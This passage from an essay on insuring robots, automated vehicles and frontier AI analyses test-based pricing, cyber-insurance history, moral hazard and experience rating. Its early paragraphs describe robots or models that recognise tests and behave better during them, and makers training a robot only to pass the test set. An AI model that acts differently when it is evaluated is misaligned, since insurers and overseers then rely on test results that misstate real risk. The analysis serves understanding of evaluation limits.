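(30,000 × 4 ÷ 9,000) + (20,000 × 8 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 173

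They would cost about $69,000. More tests on the original mix of floors would only make the underwriter more confident in the wrong figure. The underwriter can correct for wet floors because somebody recorded them, but can't correct for a difference nobody noticed. Conditions can also change after the tests, as they did for Munich Re's customer.

A maker can also train its robot to pass the test. If it retrains the robot on the 12 failed deliveries and the robot then passes all 10,000, the upper bound on its failure rate falls to 0.03% and the cautious loss to $6,000. But if the robot has learned only those 12 situations, its failure rate in a real warehouse is still about 0.12%, and the expected loss is still $24,000. Hidden tests help, but the insurer needs to keep replacing them because the maker can learn something about what to fix from every result the insurer shares.

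Hidden tests do not help if the machine can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A capable model might learn to do something similar without anyone programming it, or a robot might behave differently because simulated camera images look cleaner than real ones. If the robot recognised half of its tests and never failed those, the 12 failures would have come from only 5,000 informative tests, so the true failure rate would be 0.24% and the expected loss $48,000. Unannounced tests during normal work are harder to recognise, but an insurer can never be sure that it has removed every clue.

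Live monitoring can reveal many of these problems once the robot is at work. At a failure rate of 0.12%, the robot should fail about 5 times a month. An alarm set at 10 failures would go off by mistake in about 3% of months, but if the true rate were the wet-floor rate, the alarm would go off in the first month about 91% of the time. The insurer could then raise the price or require changes. The insurer would still have to pay for the failures that set off the alarm, and it would need logs that the maker could not edit.

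The insurer can also require coinsurance, in which the customer pays a share of every loss. With a 20% share, a customer whose robot caused $69,000 of losses would pay about $14,000. A maker that knew its test results overstated the robot's safety would then have less to gain from a low premium. But if the warehouse buys the insurance, it pays the 20%, although it did not train the robot or design the tests. Coinsurance influences the maker only if the maker is the insured party or has promised to share the warehouse's losses.

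None of these remedies does much about rare, severe failures. Suppose the robot seriously injures someone once in 100,000 deliveries, and each injury costs $1 million. There is a 90% chance that no such injury would occur in 10,000 tests, and a 61% chance that none would occur in a full year of work. Yet these injuries would add $500,000 a year to the expected loss, more than 20 times the $24,000 from ordinary failures. Even 10,000 tests without a severe failure would rule out only rates above 0.03%, so there could still be as many as 15 such injuries a year.

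Red teaming may show that such an injury is possible, but not how often it will happen. Limits on the robot's speed and force would still make it less severe. If the insurer paid at most $100,000 per accident, its expected cost for these injuries would fall from $500,000 a year to $50,000, and the customer or the injured workers would bear the other $450,000.

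## Did cyber insurance make its customers more secure?

Insurers met many of these problems earlier in cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and computer failures, such as lost income and the cost of restoring data, notifying customers and settling lawsuits. Cyber insurers, like robot insurers, have to price the risk from software without a list of the ways it can fail. Past losses are a poor guide because systems and attacks keep changing. Thousands of customers also run the same operating system or rent the same cloud servers, so one flaw can affect them all.

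Cyber risk is harder to predict than most robot accidents because hackers study each new defence and look for a way around it. Physical hazards such as wet floors don't adapt in this way. Companies can also hide many break-ins, which is harder to do with robotaxi crashes because they usually happen in public.

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the cyber insurance market. The hope, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), was that insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

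### Where the first prices came from

US insurers' rate filings with state regulators show how they first priced cyber risk. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings made in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. Insurers explained their prices in 56 of them. Some used outside surveys, while others looked at competitors' rates, borrowed from other kinds of insurance, relied on their underwriters' experience or apparently guessed. One insurer had not received a cyber claim in three years. Another took its loss trend from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage money for others.

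The cheapest contracts had a flat price. The researchers' slides, also titled *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, include one for small businesses that assumed a 0.20% yearly chance of a computer attack costing $49,800. With a loading of 35% of the premium, the price was

(0.002 × $49,800) ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ $153

This is the formula used earlier for the vehicle fleet. Every small business paid $153, however good or bad its security.

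For larger companies, insurers started from size and industry. One schedule in the slides charged a base rate of $5,000 for assets of up to $100 million and $7,000 for assets of $100 million to $250 million. Healthcare had a factor of 1.20 and construction 0.85, and raising the limit from $1 million to $10 million multiplied the price by 4.786. Combining these factors, a hospital with $200 million in assets would pay

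$7,000 × 1.20 × 4.786 ≈ $40,200

Some insurers also adjusted the price for security. One in California asked whether the customer had written security rules and whether it reviewed them every year. The insurer multiplied the price by 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers were yes, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if both were no. With these factors, the hospital's price could range from $32,200 to $48,200. The hospital could save up to a third by writing rules and reviewing them once a year, whether or not anyone followed them. Romanosky and colleagues found the same weakness in other questionnaires, which mostly covered whether rules existed and not what they contained. Only one included a question about how much the company spent on security.

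### Ransomware and the price rises

These rough prices were profitable at first. In 2017, US cyber insurers paid out 32.4% of their premiums in claims, below the typical target of 40% to 60% (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Attacks using ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, then surged, and that share rose to roughly two-thirds in 2020 and 2021. Premiums doubled or tripled for many customers (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

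| Period | Claims | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | US loss ratio of 32.4% | Stable until 2019 |
| 2020–2021 | US loss ratio of roughly two-thirds | Doubled or tripled for many customers |
| 2024 | Nearly 50,000 US claims, up almost 40% | Total US premiums down 7% |
| 2025 | Over 56,000 US claims, up 20% | Market still favoured buyers |
| October 2026 | Two Japanese insurers at 2.5 to 3 times their usual level | Possible caps and tighter terms in Japan |

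Trout blames the surge on the pandemic, when companies sent staff home faster than they could secure the connections. That probably explains part of it, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the rise in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so it seems to have begun before the lockdowns.

The loss ratio has since returned to about its earlier level, which shows that insurers can correct a bad price, but not that their customers became safer. If claims are $67 for every $100 of premium and the insurer doubles its prices, the loss ratio falls to 33.5% even if no attacks are prevented.

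Competition then pushed prices down again. US premiums fell in 2024 for the first time, to $9.14 billion, according to the *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. The number of claims rose, so insurers collected about a third less premium per claim than in 2023. The average claim may have cost less too, since the average ransom paid by US clients of the broker Aon fell by 77%.

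In October 2026, the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of cyber claim notifications, and Sompo's cyber claims were 2.5 times their average over the previous year. Claims Journal's *AI-fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (2026) links the increase to more sophisticated attacks that use AI. These figures cover only one month, and Tokio Marine still expects its cyber business to make a profit in the year to March 2027. But premiums based on the previous year's claims would have been far too low for October.

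### What insurers began to require

After the ransomware losses, insurers became stricter about whom they would cover. They widely required multi-factor authentication, which uses a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in. They also required endpoint detection, which is software on each computer that watches for signs of an attack. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) takes this consensus as proof that insurers can find safeguards that remain useful as threats change.

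An insurer's security requirements can influence a company much more than a discount. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for an association of insurance companies, points out that saving $10,000 on a premium is unlikely to persuade a company to spend $100,000 on security. The prospect of losing cover might persuade it, because many companies need insurance to win contracts from their own customers. Allianz, for example, refused to cover an airport that lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access and managed its backups poorly.

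Insurers also began to scan customers' systems from the internet. A scan can find a server with a known flaw, and the insurer can warn the customer before the next renewal. In March 2024, insurers told customers about a flaw in Citrix software and how to fix it. But an outside scan cannot show whether backups work or whether an old account still lacks multi-factor authentication.

Insurers still rely heavily on customers to report those details. *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) compared 68 application forms with three well-known security standards. The forms covered parts of the standards reasonably well but neglected many recommended measures, especially for managing security and recovering from an attack. Customers may also overstate their security measures. An insurer could check after a claim and refuse to pay if the customer had not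 kept its promises, but FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, says insurers have not enforced them this way, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or losing customers.

### Are insured companies safer?

Surveys suggest that insurers' demands change what companies buy. Pain and Romanosky cite one by the security company Sophos, in which 76% of companies had spent more on security to apply for insurance. In another, by Delinea, about 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Both firms sell such products, and buying one does not necessarily prevent an attack.

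Claims data are better evidence, though still hard to interpret. Pain and Romanosky report that companies that regularly rehearse their response to an attack are significantly less likely to make a breach claim. But a rehearsal mainly helps after hackers have got in, so it should reduce the cost of a breach more than the chance of one. The likely explanation is that companies that rehearse are also careful in other ways. The case for multi-factor authentication is stronger because investigators can trace how hackers got in. The Identity Theft Resource Center judged that it could have prevented four of the six US breaches in 2024 that had at least 100 million victims each.

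Neither finding shows whether insurance itself helps, because that requires comparing companies with and without it. Oyima-Antseleve (2023) made this comparison in *Ahead of the Breach*, using security ratings of large and mid-sized US public companies from October 2022 to October 2023. The ratings run from A to F, and companies rated F are 13.8 times as likely to suffer a breach as those rated A. Insured companies tended to have higher risk and suffer more attacks than uninsured ones. Oyima-Antseleve concludes that companies were using insurance as a substitute for better defences.

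The same pattern would appear if riskier companies simply bought more insurance. Suppose half of all companies are careless, with a 6% chance of a breach each year, and half are careful, with a 2% chance. If 60% of the careless companies and 20% of the careful ones buy cover, the breach rates are

Insured: (0.6 × 6% + 0.2 × 2%) ÷ 0.8 = 5%

Uninsured: (0.4 × 6% + 0.8 × 2%) ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3%

In this example, insured companies have 50% more breaches than uninsured ones, even though insurance changes nobody's behaviour. If insurers' requirements prevented a fifth of those breaches, the insured rate would fall from 5% to 4%. Insurance would still look harmful, because 4% is higher than the uninsured rate.

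Pain and Romanosky describe how Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen tried to separate these explanations using data from one of the largest US insurance brokers. The data covered contracts sold from 2019 to 2022 and included companies' past incidents and external security scores. A survey for 2021 and 2022 also let Ning distinguish companies that meant to apply for cover from those that got it.

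Companies were more likely to apply after an incident or a fall in their security score, which is adverse selection. Insurers relied on applicants' own answers when deciding whom to accept, and the outside security score made little difference to the decision or the premium. Insurers limited their risk mainly by capping how much cover they sold, particularly to large companies. But Ning found no evidence that companies became riskier after they bought insurance, as measured by either security scores or the number of incidents.

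Ning's result is the best available evidence against the claim that cyber insurance makes companies careless, but it does not show that insurance made them safer. Moral hazard may have offset the benefits of insurers' new requirements. Pain and Romanosky report the direction of the results but not their size, so a modest change either way is possible. An outside score could also miss improvements inside the network, such as better backups.

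Insurers now have enough claims to test which safeguards work. US insurers received nearly 50,000 claims on about 4.4 million contracts in 2024, or about 1.1 per 100 contracts. At that rate, if a safeguard cut claims by 30%, an insurer could usually detect the effect by comparing one year of claims from about 13,000 customers who had it with those from 13,000 similar customers who did not. But insurers often lack a reliable record of which customers had the safeguard when they were attacked. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers insurers bring in after an attack sometimes discourage investigators from writing this down, because the victim's opponents could use it in court.

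### Losses that reach many customers at once

A well-protected company can still suffer a loss if its software supplier fails. The estimates below show how much insurers have paid, or may pay, after such events.

| Event | What happened | Estimated insured losses |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Ransomware spread between Windows computers | $60 million |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Destructive software spread through company networks | $3 billion |
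| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A faulty update crashed Windows computers | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | An outage interrupted customers' work | $100 million to $700 million |

Trout reads the first three as evidence that insurers had priced mass events fairly well, since loss ratios stayed under control after the 2017 attacks and premiums did not jump after CrowdStrike's failure. The argument is weak for NotPetya. US cyber premiums were then about $2 billion a year, so a loss ratio of 32.4% means claims of only about $650 million. Much of the $3 billion must have fallen outside cyber policies. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under property contracts. These provided silent cover, meaning that they neither named nor excluded the risk and the insurers had not charged for it. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, but New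 Jersey courts disagreed, and Merck settled in 2024.

Cyber contracts now typically exclude war, terrorism and government-backed attacks, though some insurers will cover hostile acts that fall short of war. They also generally exclude failures of power, gas and telecommunications. These exclusions protect insurers from losses they could not pay, but they create new disputes, because identifying who was behind an attack can take months and may never be possible.

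CrowdStrike's failure was an accident, so a war exclusion would not have protected insurers. The company sells endpoint detection software, the kind of safeguard that insurers require. If an insurer's customers all meet that requirement with the same product, each may be safer from hackers, but the insurer becomes more exposed to one bad update. An insurer of robots would face the same trade-off if it required every customer to use the same safety software.

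A limit caps what the insurer pays on a contract, whatever caused the loss. Claims Journal reports that limits in Japan are typically about ¥100 million ($630,000) to several hundred million yen per contract. If one outage hit 1,000 customers with the lowest of these limits, the insurer would owe at most ¥100 billion, or about $630 million. Pain and Romanosky note that limits may be too low to protect some large customers properly. *The supply of cyber risk insurance* (Eling, Kartasheva and Ning, 2024) attributes the shortage of cover to a combination of very large possible losses, uncertainty about how likely they are, and customers who know more about their own risk than insurers do.

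### Did the experiment fail?

Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurance largely did not make its customers more secure. In their account, insurers could not measure a company's security well, so they based most premiums on its revenue and industry. Companies learned that better security would save them little money. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards mattered most, and those that asked for a thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a rival with a shorter application form. They did more to help customers cover the losses from attacks and avoid liability than to help prevent attacks.

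Trout, who works for AIUC, accepts that insurers struggled to price individual companies but argues that crude prices are still useful. A premium that rises with a company's size still charges it for taking on more risk, and an insurer can require basic safeguards without knowing exactly how much each is worth.

Trout's point about size has little force in cyber insurance. In the schedule above, a company that grew from $100 million to $250 million in assets paid only $2,000 more, too little to discourage expansion. His point about required safeguards is much stronger. Multi-factor authentication blocks a common method of attack, and some companies probably adopted it sooner because an insurer insisted. Nobody has shown how many attacks this prevented, but it very likely prevented some. Discounts for good security seem to have achieved much less.

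Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do no better with AI, because companies rarely have to report AI failures, the systems change quickly, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and most businesses depend on a few model makers. They therefore want governments to require testing and incident reports instead of relying on liability and insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers still did not develop a good way to verify what customers told them.

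Schwarcz and Wolff are less pessimistic about automated vehicles. They say insurers may be able to model crashes reliably, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. Factory robots fall somewhere between automated vehicles and computer networks. The injuries they cause are hard to hide but rare, and an engineer can check a robot's speed limiter more easily than an insurer can check a whole computer network.

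Someone still has to record accidents, even when they are visible. A California law passed in 2002 required companies to disclose breaches of personal data, but Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents more generally until 2022. The AV Safety Data Act would require such records for driverless cars while fleets are still small.

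## When do premiums make the insured party safer?

Insurance affects care in two opposite ways, which is partly why the cyber record is hard to interpret. It weakens the customer's reason to prevent losses, which is called moral hazard, but a premium that falls when the customer becomes safer restores some of that reason. Early critics worried mainly about moral hazard. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, recalls that people once considered liability insurance immoral and that the Soviet Union banned it outright. In the United States, liability insurers now make over 90% of all payments under accident law.

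### The condition for more care

Shavell uses the example of a precaution that costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 harm from 10% to 7%. It prevents $3,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. A company with no insurance and enough money to pay for the harm will buy it. A fully insured company won't if its premium stays the same either way. If the insurer can see the precaution and takes $3,000 off the premium, the company will buy it. An insurer that can't see the precaution can instead cover only $60,000 of the harm. The company then has $40,000 at stake, so the precaution cuts its expected loss by $1,200, which is more than the precaution costs.

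Now suppose the company owns only $20,000. It is judgment-proof, meaning it has too little to pay for the harm it might cause. Without insurance, the precaution saves it 3% of $20,000, or $600, so it doesn't buy the precaution. Insurance could make this company more careful if the premium reflected the precaution.

A simple condition covers all these cases. A company owns A and may cause a loss of L. A precaution lowers the chance of that loss by q. Without insurance, the company can lose no more than it owns, so the precaution saves it

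q × (the smaller of A and L)

With insurance, the company keeps a share d of the loss and the insurer pays the rest. The premium reflects a fraction α (alpha) of the company's true risk. If α is 1, the premium falls by as much as the expected claims do, and if α is 0, it doesn't change. The precaution now saves the company

q × dL + q × α(1 − d)L = q × [d + (1 − d)α] × L

Insurance raises care if the second saving is larger than the first. For a company that owns less than the loss, this means

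d + (1 − d)α > A/L

A company that can pay in full already weighs the whole loss, and the left side can't be more than 1, so a premium can't make that company more careful than it would be without insurance.

The table applies this to a company that owns $10 billion, has no deductible (d = 0) and pays a premium that reflects a fifth of its risk (α = 0.2).

| Size of the loss | What the company weighs without insurance | What it weighs with insurance | Care |
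|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | Falls |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion | Falls |
| $50 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | Stays the same |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | Rises |

Suppose a precaution cuts the chance of the $100 billion loss by one in a thousand, which prevents $100 million of expected harm. The company would spend up to $10 million on it without insurance and up to $20 million with insurance, which still leaves four-fifths of the harm out of its decision. The same cut in the chance of the $5 billion loss prevents $5 million of expected harm. The company would spend up to $5 million on that precaution without insurance, but only up to $1 million with insurance.

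A deductible makes the company weigh more of the loss. If the company keeps the first $10 billion of the $100 billion loss, d is 0.1 and it weighs 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2), or 28% of the loss. If it keeps as much of the loss as it could have paid without insurance, any α above zero makes it more careful than it would be uninsured.

Few companies would choose to buy such cover, because it pays for harm they could never have paid for themselves. In Shavell's example, the company with $20,000 would pay a $10,000 premium for full cover, and 80% of that would go towards harm beyond its means. This reluctance is the main argument for making insurance compulsory. But Shavell shows that if insurers can't observe how much care a company takes, compulsory full cover removes whatever incentive it had to be careful, and banning cover may work better. There is some evidence that compulsory cover can help. Trout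 cites studies of environmental liability that found strong signs that judgment-proof companies take too little care, and a 2019 study of drilling by Judson Boomhower in which compulsory cover improved outcomes.

The condition assumes one size of loss, insurance that covers everything except the share d, and a deductible that the company can pay. It also assumes that the company considers only average costs and is always held liable for the harm. If victims sue only half the time, the company counts only half the harm, with or without insurance, so it takes less care in both cases but the comparison between them stays the same. Trout points out that a company would lose the money it spends on precautions anyway if it went bankrupt, so precautions cost it a little less than they seem to. This effect is small when accidents are rare.

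For a small robotaxi company, the effect of insurance depends on the size of the loss. If a company has $20 million in assets and the $5 million of cover that California requires, with no deductible and α still at 0.2, insurance cuts the loss it weighs for a $5 million claim from $5 million to $1 million. For a $100 million verdict, insurance raises that loss from $20 million to $21 million, because the company weighs a fifth of the $5 million on top of its own assets. A low compulsory minimum therefore weakens the company's incentive to avoid claims it could have paid itself, and adds almost nothing to its incentive to avoid a verdict that would bankrupt it. It does help to ensure that victims receive some money.

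Insurance can affect how much a company does as well as how carefully it does it. Shavell points out that an insurer can usually measure activity, such as miles driven, more easily than care. A robotaxi company insured by the mile pays more when it expands, even if its insurer can't tell good software from bad. Workers' compensation can have the opposite effect in a factory, where a premium based on payroll falls when robots replace workers.

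### What happens when insurers watch more closely

Most of the evidence comes from already insured customers whose premiums began to depend more on their behaviour (a higher α in the formula). Such studies can show whether people respond to a better price signal, but not whether insurance makes them safer than having none.

Drivers show the clearest response to premiums. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied the first large US programme in which a car insurer tracked how its customers drove. The data covered more than one million customers from 2012 to 2016, according to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*. Drivers who accepted a short period of tracking could earn a discount on later premiums. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and volunteers became 30% safer while they were tracked.

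The 30% effect is large for a possible discount, but it applies only to volunteers and only during the tracking. Drivers who refused might have responded less. Drivers also risk their own injury or death in a crash. The formula leaves out this reason to take care, and a software developer doesn't share it.

Jin and Vasserman also modelled a rule that would let drivers take their tracking data to other insurers. They found that the insurer would then have less reason to collect the data, so it would monitor fewer drivers and customers would be worse off. This finding counts against APCIA's proposal that owners of automated vehicles should be able to share their data with any insurer. The objection is probably weaker for those vehicles than for human drivers, because the carmaker records the data anyway.

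Employers respond too, though less strongly. Under experience rating, a workers' compensation insurer compares an employer's past claims with those of similar employers and adjusts the premium. California expresses the result as a percentage, and an employer above 100% pays more than average. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) followed 14,757 employers whose percentage rose from below 100% to above it, by an average of 34 percentage points, in *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?*, a study by the state's rating bureau. A rise of that size would add about $9,400 to the annual premium of a builder with a $600,000 payroll, at the average 2022 construction rate of $4.60 per $100 of payroll before loadings.

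By the third year, these employers' claims per dollar of payroll had fallen 8% more than those of about 226,000 comparable employers, a statistically significant difference. Claims serious enough to keep someone off work had fallen 11% more. A score usually jumps because of one unusually bad year, after which claims would drop anyway, so the researchers measured the change from the year after the bad one. Some of the 8% may still come from employers responding to the injuries themselves rather than to their premiums. A factory where a press has injured three workers, for example, will probably fix the press whatever happens to its premium.

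Zhang and colleagues also looked at employers who had just become large enough for experience rating. Claims at these employers fell 17% more than at employers just below the threshold, but the difference isn't statistically significant, mostly because few of these employers had any claims.

Medium-sized employers reduced claims by 8% more than their peers, large ones by 5% and small ones by 2%. The researchers suggest that small employers have less money for safety, while many large ones already have big deductibles. A company that already bears most of its losses has little to gain from a more accurate premium. Builders had the largest reduction, 15% by the third year. Some construction projects accept bids only from companies below a certain score, so builders may have feared losing work more than paying a higher premium.

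Tompa, Cullen and McLeod (2012), in *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*, found moderate evidence that injuries are less frequent where insurers introduce experience rating, based on six studies, and where they apply it more strongly, based on seven. The effect also depends on how quickly premiums respond. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) describes a comparison of 13,000 organisations in Ontario, where they received rebates or paid surcharges at the end of each year, with 6,600 in British Columbia, where rates moved gradually. Claims fell further and faster in Ontario, but the reductions lasted longer in British Columbia.

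Fewer claims don't always mean fewer injuries. Institute for Work & Health (2012) reports that experience rating in Ontario seemed to encourage employers to manage claims more than to prevent accidents. Companies with more money at stake had fewer claims involving lost time but more claims without lost time. They also had more denied claims, and more that reopened after the employer was no longer financially responsible. An employer can produce that pattern by quickly bringing injured people back to light duties and disputing other claims. However, *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* found that after Ontario strengthened experience rating in 2004, claims for permanent impairment and sudden injuries, which are harder to reduce through claims management, also fell among 21,558 firms. But the change applied to every firm at once, so its effect is difficult to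 separate from other trends.

An insurer of robots should expect similar behaviour if it bases the premium on reported incidents. A warehouse could record a collision between a robot and a worker as a near miss, or pay for a small injury without filing a claim. Logs that neither the maker nor the warehouse can edit would make such underreporting harder.

Accidents at nuclear plants are too rare for experience rating, so insurers rely on inspections. Trout and colleagues report that premiums differ by up to about 40% based on engineers' assessments, which shows that an insurer can make premiums respond to safety without waiting for claims. We can't infer α from this difference, because there are too few accidents to tell how much the plants differ in risk. If the best plant has 40% less risk than the worst, α is 1, but if it has 80% less, α is only 0.5.

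It is also hard to tell whether those premiums prevented accidents. American Nuclear Insurers already covered plant operators' liability when the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Afterwards the industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a mutual insurer, which is owned by its customers. The mutual covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout regards this arrangement as an unusually successful case of self-regulation. But the institute relies mostly on peer pressure, backed by a federal regulator that can revoke a plant's licence. In one case, according to Trout, the institute got a plant owner's top executives fired by passing damaging information to the regulator. Premium discounts were probably a smaller incentive than pressure from peers and the regulator.

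### Can insurers act as regulators?

Legal scholars disagree about how far insurers can take over the work of safety regulators. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing regulation*, argue that insurers often have better information than government agencies and more reason to use it, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Competition also rewards insurers for finding cheap precautions, since they can require them, lower their premiums and win customers. Unlike a legal mandate, a premium lets a customer for whom a precaution is unusually expensive pay more for insurance instead.

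Many kinds of insurers try to reduce accidents. Product liability insurers review designs and quality control, workers' compensation insurers show employers how to rearrange a workplace, and car insurers pay for crash tests and have lobbied for airbags. Some environmental insurers give discounts of up to 30% to companies that follow stricter private codes. Most of these examples describe what insurers do without measuring how many accidents it prevents.

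Underground fuel tanks are the best exception. According to Ben-Shahar and Logue, accidents fell by more than 20% when a change in the law forced tank owners to move from government funds to private insurers, who charged riskier owners more. In Michigan alone, the change prevented an estimated 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved $400 million in clean-up costs, or about $133,000 a leak.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who also co-wrote the critique of cyber insurance, think insurers seldom act as regulators and that most of what they do only limits the moral hazard that insurance itself creates. A deductible, for example, leaves a customer with more at stake than full cover would, but less than having no insurance would. According to Trout, the sceptics' cases involve insurers that failed to control moral hazard or to work together, charged too little to win business, or encouraged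 customers to tick boxes and hide information.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The tank owners had cover both before and after the change, so the case shows that a premium based on risk works better than cover that ignores it. It doesn't show that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones, which is what Abraham and Schwarcz doubt. Insured tank owners may still be more careful, since Ben-Shahar and Logue note that companies often have too little capital to pay for environmental damage. The sceptics' cases show that α is often low in practice, but they don't show that it has to be low.

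The sceptics are right that premiums don't make a company safer if it can pay for the harm it causes. This follows from the arithmetic. But the condition leaves out a better argument from Ben-Shahar and Logue for how insurance can help such a company. An insurer may know about a cheap precaution that its customer has never heard of, so even a rich customer can become safer by following its advice.

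The argument that insurers can teach their customers to be safer is weaker for the makers of learned policies. An insurer that has seen accidents in hundreds of warehouses can tell a new customer where to put the walkways, but it has little to teach Waymo about training a neural network. It can still refuse to cover a robot that lacks an independent speed limiter. Shavell notes that an insurer can also check after an accident and refuse to pay if the customer skipped a precaution the contract required.

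### Who receives the price signal?

A driver who brakes earlier to earn a discount both controls the risk and pays the premium. With a learned policy, the maker decides how the machine behaves, but the premium may be paid by someone else, who has never seen the training data and couldn't change it.

Suppose a new software release would prevent $1 million of claims a year. The table shows, for three arrangements, how much of that saving reaches the company that trained the software. α is still 0.2, and the other shares are invented.

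| Arrangement | Route to the maker | Saving for the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi company pays for its own crashes | Direct | $1,000,000 |
| Car owners buy cover and get a discount | Premiums fall by $200,000, and the carmaker gains half of that through higher prices or sales | $100,000 |
| Robot users buy cover | Their insurers would have recovered 30% of the claims from the maker's insurer, which cuts the maker's premium by a fifth of that | $60,000 |

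If the release cost $300,000 to develop, only the robotaxi company would save enough on claims to justify it.

Waymo is close to the first arrangement because it develops the software and runs the cars. If it pays the first $1 million of each crash, it keeps all the savings from preventing a crash that would have cost less than that. Its parent, Alphabet, can pay for almost any single crash, so insurance can do little to make Waymo more careful and could make it less careful. An insurer can probably do the most for safety here by keeping the deductible high.

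In the second arrangement, the carmaker benefits only if insurers notice that the software has improved and lower their prices, and those lower prices attract buyers to the car. Insurers can be slow to notice. Lemonade's discount for FSD was still about 50% nine months after launch, so any improvements Tesla made in that time had not yet changed what owners paid. The discount also rewards owners for switching the software on, not for watching the road while it drives, so it gives them no extra reason to reduce the risk by supervising well.

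Tesla has more direct reasons to prevent crashes. It generally self-insures against product liability, so it would itself pay any damages that survive the appeal in the Florida case. It also sells car insurance. To the extent that it keeps the risk on those contracts, it saves the cost of a claim when a crash is prevented, without waiting for another insurer to adjust a discount.

Premiums give a robot maker the least incentive to improve safety when its customers buy the insurance. If its robot injures a warehouse worker, the employer's workers' compensation insurer pays, and that insurer usually has no separate rate for each model of robot. The employer's premium may rise later, but the employer has to work out that the robot was to blame before it can switch to another maker. Ben-Shahar and Logue see the same problem with health insurers, which don't charge people more for owning dangerous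 products. In their condensed article for the Cato Institute, they conclude that product liability insurers are much better placed to influence manufacturers, because they set a premium for each manufacturer individually.

This suggests that the maker should carry more of the loss. It could agree to reimburse its customers for their deductibles. If those came to 20% of the claims in the example, the new release would save it an extra $200,000. Or it could sell the robot with insurance included and pay the premium itself. Its α would then depend on how well its insurer could judge the software. Insurers could also charge different rates for different robots and software versions, as they already do for models of car. Customers would then see the difference in rates before they bought.

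Makers have reasons to care about safety besides insurance. Customers can refuse to buy a product with a reputation for hurting its users, and Trout argues that insurers have less to add where this pressure works. It protects a robotaxi's passengers better than the pedestrians around it, who didn't choose the car and can't switch to a competitor. Makers can also lose access to roads, and losing California's freeways probably cost Waymo more than any change in its premium would have.

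Even when the company that develops the software pays the premium, the cost may not influence the engineers who decide whether a release is ready. They make that decision every few weeks, while the premium is a single annual figure in the finance team's budget. For insurance costs to affect releases, the company has to trace each claim to a software version and count its cost against that version. This is easiest when the company pays for crashes as they happen.

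Experience rating is far too slow to make robots safer, because a robot will probably be running different software by the time an injury it caused affects the employer's premium. California bases an employer's experience rating on a three-year period that ends a year before the new contract begins. An injury caused by a warehouse robot in 2026 would first affect the premium in 2028 and would stay in the calculation until 2030.

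## Could insurance make frontier AI developers more careful?

Frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the most capable general-purpose AI models, which other companies use to answer customers, write software and, increasingly, direct robots. One careless decision by a developer can therefore cause losses at thousands of businesses and, in the worst case, harm people who have never used the model. Insurance can make developers more careful only if insurers cover such losses at a price or on terms that depend on what the developers do.

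### Cover that nobody priced

Most insurance for AI today is silent cover, meaning that the contract does not mention AI. A company's professional liability insurance may pay if its chatbot gives a client bad advice, and its general liability insurance may pay if an AI agent damages a customer's equipment. Trout reports that brokers expect existing contracts to cover most of the AI losses seen so far. Insurers could dispute some of these claims, but courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

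Silent cover gives nobody a reason to be careful, because a company that uses an AI agent to process refunds pays the same premium as one that employs people to do it. Underwriters may also underestimate the risk. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey they cite, only one business in five said it had a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents.

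Insurers have begun to exclude AI risk from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard contract wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One of them, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. The law firm Fenwick notes the same pattern with cyber risk, which insurers first covered without naming it in their policies, then excluded, and then covered under separate contracts.

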